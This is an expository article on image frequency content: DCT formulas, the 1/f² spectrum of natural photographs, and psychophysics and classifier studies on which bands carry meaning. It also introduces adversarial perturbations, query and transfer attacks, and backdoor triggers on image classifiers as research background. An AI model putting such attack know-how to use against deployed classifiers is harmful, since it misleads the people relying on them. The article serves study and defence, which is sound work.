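# Low-frequency image content and attacks on the image spectrum

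## What does it mean to split an image into frequencies?

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three per pixel in colour (red, green and blue). The same photograph can also be described as a list of wave patterns. These are stripes and checks of light and dark, some broad and some fine, each with a weight for how strongly it appears in the picture. Adding up the weighted patterns gives back the photograph. Engineers use this description to compress images. Since the late 2010s, researchers in machine-learning security have also used it to work out which small changes to a picture will cause an image classifier, a program that gives pictures labels such as "tabby cat", to get the label wrong.

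In a photograph of a dog on a gravel path, the sky shifts gradually from pale to deeper blue across the frame, and the dog is one dark mass on lighter ground. Broad waves describe these slow changes well. The dog's hair and the gravel alternate between light and dark every few pixels, so describing them takes fine waves. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of full light-dark cycles it completes across the image (cycles per image) or across each degree of the viewer's field of view (cycles per degree). Cycles per degree depends on how far the viewer is from the image. A pattern with 14 cycles, in a photograph that fills 10 degrees of someone's vision, has 1.4 cycles per degree, and roughly double that from twice as far away.

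A single object usually spans many frequencies. The outline of the dog against the sky combines a broad wave, which makes one side dark and the other light, with a series of finer waves that make the change abrupt. Blurring the photograph removes the finer waves, so the outline softens but the dark mass stays in place.

### The discrete cosine transform

Most of the attacks discussed below rely on the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which computes the weights, or coefficients. For a square grey image X with d pixels to a side, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, define the coefficient V(j, k) as

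V(j, k) = N(j) N(k) Σₘ Σₙ X(m, n) cos(π(m + ½)j / d) cos(π(n + ½)k / d)

Here m and n index the rows and columns of pixels, j and k index the patterns, and all four run from 0 to d − 1. The factor N(j) is √(1/d) when j = 0 and √(2/d) otherwise. In a colour image, the formula applies to each colour channel separately.

To compute each coefficient, we multiply the image by a wave pattern, pixel by pixel, and add up the products. The total is large when the image brightens and darkens in step with the pattern. The pattern with j = k = 0 is flat, so its coefficient measures only overall brightness. As n runs along a row, the angle inside the cosine grows from about 0 to about kπ. A full cycle takes 2π, so **DCT index k means k/2 cycles per image** (for example, index 28 means 14 cycles).

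The way back uses the same patterns. Multiply each one by its coefficient, add them all up, and the original pixels return:

X(m, n) = Σⱼ Σₖ N(j) N(k) V(j, k) cos(π(m + ½)j / d) cos(π(n + ½)k / d)

This works because the patterns are orthonormal. Each has length 1 once the factors N are in place, and any two different patterns, multiplied together pixel by pixel, sum to zero. Romberg and Davenport (2019) leave the proof as an exercise in their course notes. Strang (1999), in *The Discrete Cosine Transform*, gives one that also explains where the cosines come from. He replaces each value in a row of pixels by twice itself minus its two neighbours, mirroring the row at its ends. This multiplies a DCT cosine by 2 − 2cos(πk/d) but changes the shape of nearly any other row. The operation is a symmetric matrix, and patterns that such a matrix only rescales, by different amounts, are always orthogonal.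 The multiplier rises from 0 for the flat pattern towards 4 for the finest one, so it measures how much a pattern changes from one pixel to the next.

Orthonormality also preserves length. Square the formula for X and sum over all pixels: every product of two different patterns vanishes, and what remains is

Σ X(m, n)² = Σ V(j, k)²

The energy of a frequency band, which is the sum of its squared coefficients, is therefore a share of the energy in the pixels. Because the transform is linear, the coefficients of an altered image are those of the original plus those of the alteration. The alteration has the same length in pixels as in coefficients.

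All of this depends on the factors N, which not everyone uses. The lecture notes in MIT's *Discrete Cosine Transform* divide every sum by the number of pixels instead. The first coefficient is then the average pixel value, which is convenient, but the squared coefficients no longer add up to the energy of the image.

### Four pixels by hand

Take a single row of four pixels with the values 100, 120, 130 and 140. For one row the formula loses one of its two cosines and one factor N, which is the form that Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, write down. There are four patterns:

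| k | Cycles across the row | Pattern | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 245.0 |
| 1 | ½ | 0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653 | −28.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500, −0.500, −0.500, 0.500 | −5.0 |
| 3 | 1½ | 0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271 | −4.3 |

The coefficient for k = 1 is 0.653 × 100 + 0.271 × 120 − 0.271 × 130 − 0.653 × 140, or about −28.8. It is negative because the pattern's values fall from left to right while the row's values rise.

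The squared pixels sum to 60,900, and so do the squared coefficients (60,025 + 831.6 + 25 + 18.4). The flat pattern accounts for nearly all of that, but it reflects only the row's overall brightness. The slowest wave holds 95 per cent of the remaining energy, which describes variation along the row. Rebuilding the row without the two finest patterns gives 103.7, 114.7, 130.3 and 141.3, which is the same climb with its unevenness smoothed out. The squared errors add up to 43.4, which equals the energy of the two discarded coefficients.

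### Blocks, Fourier transforms and borders

The formula above transforms the whole image at once. JPEG, as Strang describes it, cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and transforms each one separately, giving 64 coefficients per block, which it then rounds to save space. The same index k therefore refers to very different frequencies in the two cases. In a block, k = 1 is half a cycle per 8 pixels. An image 224 pixels wide has 28 blocks across, so the slowest wave inside a block corresponds to 14 cycles per image. Anything slower shows up mainly as differences in average brightness between blocks.

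The Fourier transform, which is older than the DCT and related to it, combines a cosine and a sine at each frequency. This gives an amplitude, which measures the wave's strength, and a phase, which gives the position of its crests. A DCT coefficient is a single signed number for a wave whose crests have fixed positions relative to the image border. If the image shifts sideways and wraps around at the edges, the Fourier amplitudes stay the same and only the phases change, whereas the DCT coefficients change in size. A pure Fourier wave therefore generally spreads over several DCT coefficients.

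The DCT handles an image's borders better than the Fourier transform does. The Fourier transform implicitly repeats the image side by side, so the right border of one copy meets the left border of the next. As Strang points out, these borders rarely match. The resulting jump takes many high-frequency waves to describe, and those waves don't correspond to anything in the scene. The DCT avoids the jump by implicitly mirroring the image at its border.

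Papers differ on where "low" ends, so two results about "low frequencies" may describe bands that barely overlap. In their 2018 experiments, Guo and colleagues kept an eighth of the indices along each axis. For a 224-pixel image, that is a corner of 28 by 28 coefficients, with frequencies up to 13.5 cycles per image along either axis. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, worked with 299-pixel images and tried several corners, including one of 128 by 128, which reaches 63.5 cycles. Their widest "low" band, 256 by 256, contains 73 per cent of all the coefficients. Maiya and colleagues number the 64 patterns of an 8-by-8 block from smooth to busy and call 0 to 32 low. In the Fourier transform the index counts whole cycles, so limits given as Fourier indices need a different conversion. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier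 Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, keep a square of chosen width around frequency zero, and a width of 3 lets through at most one cycle in each direction.

### Perturbations and their budgets

A perturbation δ is a change that someone adds to an image x, usually a small one, in order to alter a model's output. Researchers measure its size in one of two ways. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the total length: square all the changes, add them, take the root. The perturbation budget ε is the most that the chosen norm may reach. Attackers then look for the δ within the budget that does the most damage, which Maiya and colleagues write as

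maximise L(h(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where h is the model, y the correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so papers tend to state l-infinity budgets as fractions of 255. Maiya and colleagues allowed 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of ordinary photographs. Sharma and colleagues allowed 16/255 or more. Small changes to single pixels add up: shifting each of the 150,528 values in a 224-pixel colour image by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 12.

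Neither norm depends on frequency. On the row of four pixels, the perturbations (2, 2, −2, −2) and (2, −2, 2, −2) both have an l-infinity norm of 2 and an l2 norm of 4. But the first has 85 per cent of its energy in the slowest wave, k = 1, while the second has 85 per cent in the fastest, k = 3. A person might well notice one and miss the other, so Sharma and colleagues treat norms of this kind as poor measures of visibility.

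### Band masks

To confine a perturbation or an image to a frequency band, we transform it, set every coefficient outside the band to zero, and transform it back. Low-pass filtering does this with a mask that keeps the low indices, and high-pass filtering uses one that keeps the high indices. Besides low, middle and high masks, Sharma and colleagues used a mask that keeps the same number of coefficients as the low mask, chosen at random. Any mask leaves an attacker fewer directions to search, so the random mask serves as a control for how much of an effect comes from that reduction alone.

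Masking never increases a perturbation's l2 norm, since it deletes squared terms from a sum, but it can increase the l-infinity norm. For example, keeping only k = 0 and k = 1 of (2, 2, −2, −2) gives (2.41, 1, −1, −2.41). The l2 norm drops from 4 to 3.7, but the largest change to a pixel rises from 2 to 2.41, which exceeds a budget of 2. A common remedy in l-infinity attacks is to keep only the sign of each value and move every pixel by the full allowance. Here that gives (2, 2, −2, −2) again, including the high-frequency part that the mask had removed. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their l2 perturbations stay strictly inside the chosen band but their l-infinity perturbations do not. A perturbation described as "low-frequency" can therefore contain some high frequencies, even when the mask itself is exact.

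### What the attacker knows

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an input an adversarial example if it closely resembles an original but changes the model's prediction. NIST sorts attacks partly by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute its gradients, which measure how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss. Few outsiders have that much access, so white-box tests mostly measure how well a system performs in the worst case.

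In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images to the target model and see its outputs, which sometimes include confidence scores and sometimes are just a label. Each image sent is a query, and the number of queries is the main thing the attacker tries to limit. A transfer attack needs no access to the target's gradients. The attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute model and then tries it on the target, which often works because different models make related mistakes. Sharma and colleagues use "black-box" for transfer without queries, while Guo and colleagues use it for attacks that depend on queries. Below, "black-box" refers only to attacks that depend on queries.

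Adversarial training is the best-known defence. During training, the developer repeatedly generates perturbed images that mislead the current version of the model and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. NIST counts it among the few defences that have withstood stronger attacks, though it takes more computing time and usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead interferes before training ends. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images, typically along with a false label, and the model learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. The earliest version that NIST describes, BadNets from 2017, used a small patch. Later triggers can cover the whole image, and for those it makes sense to ask which frequencies they occupy.

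### Energy, label information and sensitivity

These tools can measure where in the spectrum an image's energy lies, where the information about its label lies, and where a model is easiest to mislead. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Energy can be measured from images alone, by transforming each one, squaring the magnitudes of its coefficients, and adding up the squares within each frequency band. Measuring label information requires labeled images and a person or model to classify them after filtering. Sensitivity is specific to a trained model and can be measured by adding perturbations of equal size in different bands and counting the model's errors.

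Guo and colleagues treat the three as one in a few lines. They reason that JPEG compression works because the content of natural images is in the low frequencies, so image classifiers plausibly learn to respond especially to low frequencies, and an attack should target them. The hunch was productive, but a successful attack is evidence about sensitivity, and it would have succeeded just as well if the label information had been in other frequencies.

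Yin and colleagues measured the three separately in 2019, on the models of that time, and found that they did not match. Energy was concentrated in the low frequencies, as expected. Yet models trained and tested on ImageNet pictures reduced to fine detail nearly invisible to people still labelled more than half of them correctly. Ordinarily trained models were also highly sensitive to added noise everywhere except at the lowest frequencies, where the energy is greatest. Two years later, Maiya and colleagues found that sensitivity also varied with the training data. Ordinary models trained on CIFAR-10 reacted most to perturbations at high frequencies, while those trained on ImageNet reacted most to perturbations at low and middle frequencies.

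## Why do low frequencies hold most of a photograph's energy?

Fine waves are weaker than broad ones in nearly every photograph, and they weaken at a fairly regular rate. If the frequency doubles, the power of a wave drops to about a quarter. Power here means the squared Fourier amplitude of a single wave, averaged over directions and usually over many pictures. As a formula:

power ∝ 1/f²

Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, traces this finding to a 1957 paper by Deriugin, who measured television signals. Other researchers rediscovered it in 1978 and again in 1987.

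### The measurements

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to the patterns they do, so he needed to know what images the eye usually receives. He took six photographs in England and Greece, of scenes without buildings or roads, and corrected them for the blur of his camera and film. In all six, amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, so power fell roughly as 1/f². The sample is small, and Field warned that it might be biased.

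Ruderman and William Bialek photographed a wood in New Jersey through a wide lens and a long lens. The power spectra of the two sets of pictures overlapped in frequency and together formed a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, over almost 2.5 orders of magnitude in frequency. Power fell as 1/f^1.81, slightly more slowly than Field's rule predicts. In pictures of beaches, it fell as about 1/f^2.3.

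He also checked this without a Fourier transform, by averaging the woodland pictures over larger and larger blocks of pixels and measuring how much contrast remained (the standard deviation of the logarithm of brightness). If the pixels varied independently, averaging over blocks of 32 by 32 would leave about 3 per cent of the contrast, because the ups and downs would mostly cancel. At the rate of decline he measured, about half the contrast would remain.

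Later studies of other collections found similar exponents. Koroteev and Aistov (*On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations*, 2022) cut 12,000 patches from a standard set of nature photographs and found an exponent close to 2. Lakhal, Darmon and colleagues (*Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images*, 2023) divided one photograph of the Okavango Delta into fifteen patches, some mostly sky and others full of branches and bushes. At low frequencies, the exponent was 2.0 ± 0.1 in every patch.

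Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, found that power fell more steeply, nearly as 1/f³, in STL10, a collection of 96-pixel pictures with a wide range of subjects. The analysis used grey versions of the pictures and excluded those with black or white bars at the edges. An exponent of 2 is therefore typical for outdoor scenes, but a particular dataset can differ considerably.

### Why the exponent is near two

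Field's explanation starts from viewing distance. If a photographer doubles their distance from a wall, every pattern on the wall completes twice as many cycles per degree, so the energy that was between 2 and 4 cycles per degree moves to between 4 and 8. If near and far views are equally common, photographs as a group should look statistically the same after such a move. The band from 4 to 8 must then hold as much energy as the band from 2 to 4, and so must every other octave (a range from one frequency to its double).

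To find which law does this, we have to count waves. An image has two dimensions, so the waves with frequency f lie on a circle of circumference 2πf, and there are more of them at higher frequencies. If each has power A/f², the energy between f₁ and f₂ is

∫ (A/f²) · 2πf df = 2πA ln(f₂/f₁)

The energy between two frequencies depends only on their ratio, so every octave holds the same amount. No other power law has this property in two dimensions.

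Scale invariance implies 1/f², but this doesn't explain why images would be scale-invariant. Mumford, in *Pattern Theory*, gives two reasons to expect it. The main one, which comes from Field, is that people see the world from many different distances. The lesser one is that scenes are cluttered. Most objects are opaque, have parts or markings of their own, and belong to groups of larger things, so there is something to see at every size. Mumford adds that sound and touch are not scale-invariant.

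In 1997 Ruderman turned the clutter into a model, which Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, go through in detail. Imagine someone walking over an endless floor, dropping cardboard shapes at random places. Each shape has a random size and a single random shade of grey, and later shapes cover earlier ones. Two points in the finished picture are alike if they lie on the same piece of cardboard and unrelated if they don't. The correlation between points a distance x apart is therefore a constant times P(x), the probability that both lie on the same piece:

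P(x) = p₂(x) / (p₁(x) + p₂(x))

Here p₂ is the probability that a randomly dropped shape covers both points, and p₁ that it covers exactly one. The formula makes sense if we look down through the pile. The points share an object exactly when the first shape that covers either of them covers both. Ruderman showed that if the apparent sizes of the shapes follow a power law, P(x) does too. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlation, so it also follows a power law.

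Real scenes fit this model only roughly. To compare it with his photographs, Ruderman had to divide them into objects by hand, counting leaves as part of their tree, and he admitted that there was no fully objective way to do this. But outlines seem to matter more than shading. When he turned every pixel of the woodland pictures either black or white, the exponent changed only from 1.81 to 1.80.

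Koroteev and Aistov simulated a version of the cardboard model with square patches. When the number of patches of side N fell as 1/N³, the simulated pictures had an exponent near 2, like their photographs. When all the patches were the same size, the exponent was near 3.

Researchers disagree about how specific the distribution of object sizes must be. *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images*, a 2001 article in *Vision Research*, rejects the claim that the sizes must follow a power law. It explains that the spectrum of a single uniform region is flat for waves much longer than the region and falls as 1/f³ for waves much shorter. A picture with many regions averages these slopes, so a wide variety of sizes should give exponents between 1.5 and 3, with a mean near 2. The simulations are consistent with both views. Sharp-edged objects of mixed sizes easily give an exponent in that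 range, but in Koroteev and Aistov's model the exact value depended on the distribution of sizes. A set of pictures that each show one large object on a plain background should have an exponent nearer 3, which may partly explain Randono's result.

### Most of the energy in few coefficients

Low frequencies hold most of a photograph's energy in the sense that a low-frequency coefficient holds much more than a high-frequency one. This is true even if every octave holds the same energy, because high octaves contain far more waves than low ones, so each wave gets a much smaller share.

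Take a grey image 224 pixels wide and remove its mean brightness. The slowest whole wave has 1 cycle per image and the finest along a row has 112, since a cycle needs at least two pixels. Draw the border of the low band at 14 cycles. The number of waves grows with the square of the frequency, so the low band contains (14/112)² = 1/64 of them, or 1.6 per cent. Its share of the energy is

ln 14 / ln 112 = 2.64 / 4.72 ≈ 56 per cent

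The range from 1 to 112 cycles covers 6.8 octaves, of which 3.8 lie below 14 cycles. The top octave, from 56 to 112 cycles, contains three quarters of the waves but only 15 per cent of the energy. On average, a wave below 14 cycles carries 80 times as much energy as one above it.

These figures are based on continuous frequencies starting at 1 cycle. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) also has waves of half a cycle, which are the strongest. If we give each DCT coefficient a weight of 1/(j² + k²) and add up the weights, the 28 by 28 corner that Guo and colleagues used for their attacks, again 1/64 of the coefficients, holds about 70 per cent of the total weight. The figure of 56 per cent is therefore somewhat low for a DCT mask.

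The exponent affects the result more than these counting details do. The next table repeats the calculation for a 224-pixel image with each measured exponent, again counting from 1 cycle and setting the border at 14.

| Pictures | Power falls as | Energy below 14 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Ruderman, woods | 1/f^1.81 | 45% |
| Field; Koroteev and Aistov; Lakhal and colleagues | 1/f² | 56% |
| Ruderman, beaches | 1/f^2.3 | 72% |
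| Randono, STL10 | 1/f³ | 94% |

So "most of the energy" could mean anything from a little under half to nearly all of it, even with the same border between low and high frequencies.

### The second route: neighbouring pixels are alike

Compression engineers usually reach the same conclusion without modelling scenes or objects. They start from the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The simplest model of this is a first-order Markov signal, in which each pixel is ρ times its left-hand neighbour plus independent noise. Pixels d places apart then have correlation ρ^d. Compression textbooks often set ρ to 0.95.

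Each such model has a best possible set of patterns, called the Karhunen-Loève transform. We find it by writing the correlations between all pairs of pixels as a matrix and taking its eigenvectors, the patterns that the matrix only rescales. Their coefficients are uncorrelated, and for any m, the first m coefficients hold as much of the variance (energy averaged over many signals, with the mean removed) as those of any m orthonormal patterns can. This packing of energy into few coefficients is called energy compaction. However, the best patterns change with the signal, and there is no general fast way to compute the transform.

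Ahmed, Natarajan and Rao (1974), in *Discrete Cosine Transform*, proposed the DCT, which has a fast algorithm, as a fixed substitute for the Karhunen-Loève transform. In their comparison, the DCT came closer to the Karhunen-Loève transform than the Fourier transform and two other fixed transforms did.

The DCT cosines are very nearly the best patterns for the Markov signal because they are almost eigenvectors of its matrix. A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, and here the inverse is much simpler, with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and right beside it. Apart from a constant factor, the inverse equals ρ times the matrix in Strang's proof (twice each pixel minus its two neighbours, with mirrored ends), plus (1 − ρ)² times the identity, plus a small correction of ρ(1 − ρ) in two corners. Without that correction, the cosines would be exact eigenvectors. With ρ = 0.95,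 the correction in each corner is only 0.0475, while the diagonal entries are about 1.9. The largest visible difference is in the first pattern, which is flat in the DCT, whereas the optimal one is a shallow arch, about 7 per cent lower at the ends than in the middle when there are eight pixels. This difference disappears as ρ approaches 1.

The near-match does not depend entirely on the Markov model. *On the Approximation of the Discrete Karhunen-Loeve Transform for Stationary Processes* derives transforms closely related to the DCT for any signal in which correlation depends only on distance, whatever form that dependence takes. Randono found that the correlation between two pixels in the STL10 pictures depended almost only on the distance between them. After a Fourier transform, the coefficients were practically uncorrelated.

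### Eight pixels with correlation 0.95

Give each of eight pixels in a row a variance of 1, so that the total is 8. The flat DCT pattern has the value 1/√8 at every pixel, so the variance of its coefficient is one eighth of the sum of all 64 entries in the correlation matrix:

(8 + 2 × (7ρ + 6ρ² + 5ρ³ + 4ρ⁴ + 3ρ⁵ + 2ρ⁶ + ρ⁷)) / 8 = 56.2 / 8 = 7.02

The same calculation with the half-cycle cosine gives 0.57, and the other six coefficients share the remaining 0.40. The first two coefficients therefore hold 7.60 of the total variance of 8, or 95.0 per cent. The two best patterns of the Karhunen-Loève transform would hold 95.1 per cent.

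Extending the model from a row to a block of 8 by 8 pixels usually means assuming that it is separable, so that the correlation between two pixels is the product of a horizontal part and a vertical part. The shares of variance then multiply too, so **4 of the 64 coefficients**, those with j and k equal to 0 or 1, hold 0.95 × 0.95, or **about 90 per cent, of the variance**.

The correlation of 0.95 is an assumption, though, and it is too high for some scenes. In Ruderman's woodland pictures, predicting a pixel from its vertical neighbour left an error nearly 70 per cent as large as the pixel's own variation, which implies a correlation of only about 0.7 if the prediction is linear. With ρ = 0.7, the first two coefficients of a row hold 70 per cent of the variance, and the four corresponding coefficients of a block hold 49 per cent.

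### Why one model gives 56 per cent and the other 90

Part of the gap arises because 4 of 64 is four times as large a fraction as 1 of 64. Under the 1/f² law, moving the border to 28 cycles keeps a sixteenth of the waves and raises their share of the energy from 56 to 71 per cent. In the block model, the single flat coefficient, 1 of 64, holds 77 per cent of the energy because it contains most of the slow variation across the whole image.

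The remaining gap, 71 against 90, comes from how steeply the two spectra fall. In the Markov model, the spectrum along a single row falls as 1/f², except at the lowest frequencies. In an image that obeys Field's two-dimensional law, the spectrum of a row falls only as 1/f, because each horizontal frequency collects energy from waves at every vertical frequency. The Markov model is also separable, which means its two-dimensional spectrum is the product of a horizontal and a vertical spectrum, so power falls as 1/f⁴ along the diagonals. Images that follow the Markov model therefore have much less fine detail, especially diagonal detail, than images that follow Field's law.

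The 1/f² law describes photographs better over a wide range of frequencies. The block model has a narrower use, which is to explain why JPEG can round off most of the 64 coefficients in a block with little loss. Both models rest on correlations between pairs of pixels and use no information about what the picture shows. Batterman and Woodward argue that such correlations can help to tell whether two pixels belong to the same object but can't tell a dog from a cat. Showing that the energy also carries the meaning therefore takes separate evidence.

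### Where the law weakens

Field named two exceptions, grass and the night sky. Neither has objects of many sizes, since blades of grass are all about equally wide and stars are little more than points. He also tested an artificial picture of scattered dots, and its energy was spread over nearly all the Fourier coefficients. If a spectrum were completely flat, the lowest 1/64 of the waves would hold only 1/64 of the energy.

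Printed text resembles the dots more than a landscape. Its strokes are a few pixels wide all over the page, so by the reasoning about uniform regions its spectrum should stay fairly flat up to the frequency of the strokes, with peaks at the frequencies where lines and letters repeat. Line art is slightly different because a long thin line contributes only to waves that run across it, so the spectrum averaged over directions falls as about 1/f. With that exponent, the waves below 14 cycles in a 224-pixel image would hold 12 per cent of the energy, not 56. Screenshots mix text with large plain panels, so their spectrum depends on how much of each they contain. None of these kinds of image has the random viewing distance that Mumford puts first among his reasons. For example, a letter on a screen is usually the same size from one screenshot to the next.

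Some medical images lack it too, because the machine fixes the scale. The cardboard model also doesn't apply as it stands to X-rays, because the shadows of overlapping tissues add up and no tissue hides another. Low frequencies can still be strong in such images, but the exponent has to be measured for each kind of scan.

Even in ordinary photographs, the highest frequencies are an unreliable guide to the scene. Lakhal and colleagues attribute the shape of the spectrum at these frequencies to the camera's calibration, optical blur and later processing, regardless of what the image patch shows.

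Energy is less concentrated in very small images because they span fewer frequencies. The 32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10 cover only four octaves, from 1 to 16 cycles per image. If energy follows 1/(j² + k²) across the DCT coefficients, the lowest 1/64 of them hold about 53 per cent of the energy, compared with 70 per cent in a 224-pixel image. In a CIFAR-10 picture, that 1/64 is a corner of only 4 by 4 coefficients, so its share of the energy depends on a few strong waves.

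## Do low frequencies also carry most of the meaning?

Researchers test whether a photograph's strongest waves are also its most informative by removing part of the spectrum and asking a person or a model to identify what the picture shows. The results are hard to interpret because people can often recognize a picture from either its low or its high frequencies alone, so a band can be enough for recognition without being necessary.

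### Scenes in 32 pixels

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman shrank photographs to test how few pixels people need to recognise a scene. Six people sorted 585 colour photographs, shown at 8 to 256 pixels a side, into 15 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, forest, highway and store. The researchers enlarged the small pictures smoothly, since visible square pixels make recognition harder. At 32 by 32 pixels, people were right more than 80 per cent of the time, only 7 per cent below their score at full resolution. They did much worse with fewer pixels.

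A picture 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles across its width, so shrinking a 256-pixel picture to that size works much like a low-pass filter with a cutoff at 16 cycles per image. Such a filter keeps 1/64 of the coefficients and, by the 1/f² law, about 57 per cent of the energy. For this task, then, a small share of strong waves held most of the information people needed.

Six other people who saw grey versions needed about 64 by 64 pixels, or up to 32 cycles per image, so colour made up for the loss of an octave of detail.

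*How many pixels make an image?* (Torralba, 2009) reports that people can also name four or five objects per scene in such thumbnails with 80 per cent accuracy, though some of these objects are unrecognisable when cut out and shown alone. For example, a pale smudge next to a bed is probably a lamp, but a viewer would struggle to identify it without the bed. Part of the meaning comes from the viewer's knowledge of bedrooms, which the viewer can apply because the low frequencies show the room's layout.

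### Does recognition start with the coarse pattern?

Many vision scientists think that people also use low frequencies before high ones. *Task and Spatial Frequency Modulations of Object Processing* summarises Moshe Bar's model of object recognition, in which a fast pathway carries low frequencies to the front of the brain, where they produce a first guess about the object. This guess leaves the brain fewer possibilities to check against finer detail.

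The best-known evidence for this order comes from Philippe Schyns and Aude Oliva, who made hybrid images in 1994. A hybrid might combine the low frequencies of a city with the high frequencies of a highway. According to *The neural bases of spatial frequency processing during scene perception*, people who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds mostly responded to the low-frequency scene, while those who saw it for 150 milliseconds mostly responded to the high-frequency one.

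*Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures* describes control conditions in which people also did well when a picture contained only low or only high frequencies. Each band therefore held enough information to identify the scene, and viewing time affected which one people used when the two conflicted. Oliva and Schyns later revised their account to allow for people using either coarse or fine information.

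Wiesmann, Caplette and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible time course of spatial frequency use during scene categorization*, objected that most such experiments compare only two broad bands in two orders. They showed 90 people videos, each a third of a second long, of grey photographs in which random frequencies appeared and faded at random moments. They then worked out which frequencies had helped, and when, by comparing the videos that led to right answers with those that led to wrong ones.

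The order in which frequencies helped depended on the task. People relied on fairly high frequencies to tell a kitchen from an office, bathroom or bedroom. When they had to tell coasts, forests, fields and mountains apart, high frequencies helped early and low ones later, the reverse of the standard account. Low frequencies helped first only when people had to decide between indoors and outdoors, and even then the useful frequencies rose and then fell again.

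Earlier experiments with the same kind of random sampling had measured which frequencies people use to recognise scenes, but Wiesmann and colleagues only partly reproduced the results. In the earlier experiments, people relied on 1 to 15 cycles per image to tell indoors from outdoors, 13 to 15 to name a particular outdoor scene, and 24 to 32 to name a particular room. Those experiments used grey pictures. A thumbnail must be 64 pixels across to hold 32 cycles, and Torralba and colleagues found that people could sort grey scenes at that same size.

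### When fine detail beats a blur

Berman, Golomb and Walther (2017), in *Scene content is predominantly conveyed by high spatial frequencies*, found a result that seems to contradict the thumbnails. They made three greyscale versions of photographs of beaches, forests, cities and highways: one intact, one with only the waves below 17 cycles per image, and one with only the waves above 136. They then gave all three the same average brightness and contrast. Eighteen students saw each picture for an average of 36 milliseconds before a mask replaced it, and then chose one of the four categories, so guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

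| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Intact | 78.2% |
| Above 136 cycles | 69.0% |
| Below 17 cycles | 41.3% |

The low-pass cutoff of 17 cycles is almost the same as the highest frequency a 32-pixel thumbnail can hold, yet people did far worse with four categories of low-pass images than with fifteen categories of thumbnails. Colour and viewing conditions probably explain most of the gap. The thumbnails were in colour, and Torralba and colleagues describe no similar mask or time limit.

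The disagreement with Schyns and Oliva is harder to explain, since their pictures also appeared very briefly. One possible reason is that the studies used different cutoffs for the low band. Wiesmann and colleagues note that scene studies have set the cutoff anywhere from 1.1 to 4 cycles per degree, whereas Berman and colleagues set it at 0.75. But the comparison also depends on whether frequency is measured per degree or per image. Berman and colleagues' pictures were almost 23 degrees wide, so 0.75 cycles per degree came to 17 cycles per image. In the 6-degree pictures of Wiesmann and colleagues, the same cutoff would have been 4.5 cycles per image.

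The waves above 136 cycles are faint in an ordinary photograph, but Berman and colleagues amplified them when they equalised the contrast, so their experiment compares the two bands at equal energy. It shows that the fine waves contain plenty of information about the scene, but not that people depend on them when looking at an unaltered photograph. The researchers also mention that washed-out pictures may hold people's attention less well.

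They also scanned the brains of ten other people and trained a program to use activity in scene-processing areas to identify the kind of scene a person was viewing. Its accuracy did not differ significantly between high-frequency and intact pictures. For low-frequency pictures, it did no better than chance in any of the four main areas, although it beat chance in the rear part of one. With ten people, failing to beat chance is weak evidence that the information is missing.

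Line drawings fit the same pattern. Berman and colleagues describe them as almost entirely high-frequency and cite previous work in which line drawings and colour photographs produced the same brain patterns for scene categories. "Almost entirely" is a little strong, given the earlier estimate that about 12 per cent of the energy in line art is low-frequency, but people easily recognise a beach in a line drawing.

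### The octave people use for objects

Removing frequencies shows which ones people can manage without, but not which ones they use when the whole picture is available. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* by keeping all the frequencies and adding noise to one octave at a time. If people rely on a band, noise in that band should hurt their performance most.

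Fourteen people sorted grey, low-contrast ImageNet pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck, with no time limit. The researchers added noise to the pictures in seven frequency bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, and at four strengths. For each band, they found how much noise it took to lower accuracy to 50 per cent, and they fitted a bell curve to the results.

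The curve was only one octave wide and typically peaked between 28 and 56 cycles per image. Much stronger noise in other bands did little harm. Earlier studies had found similarly narrow bands for reading single letters and detecting plain stripes, but Subramanian and colleagues had expected a wider band for objects because objects vary so much in size and shape.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a band's energy does not determine how much meaning it carries. The noise had the same power in every octave, and pictures that follow the 1/f² law also have equal energy in every octave, so the noise was about equally strong relative to the picture in each band. If a band's usefulness depended only on its energy, the curve would have been flat. Some of the curve's shape may come from the eye's uneven sensitivity to frequency, but that is also a reason not to infer meaning from the energy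 spectrum.

The peak lies above the 16 cycles that a 32-pixel thumbnail can hold, so people can evidently recognise a great deal without their preferred band. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise and removing frequencies give different results in people, and they leave the comparison for later work.

### Networks trained on filtered pictures

Researchers can go further with models by training a network from the start on pictures that contain only one band. The networks below are image classifiers from 2019 to 2021. A better network might extract more from the same pictures, so the accuracies are best seen as lower limits on how much information about the label a band contains.

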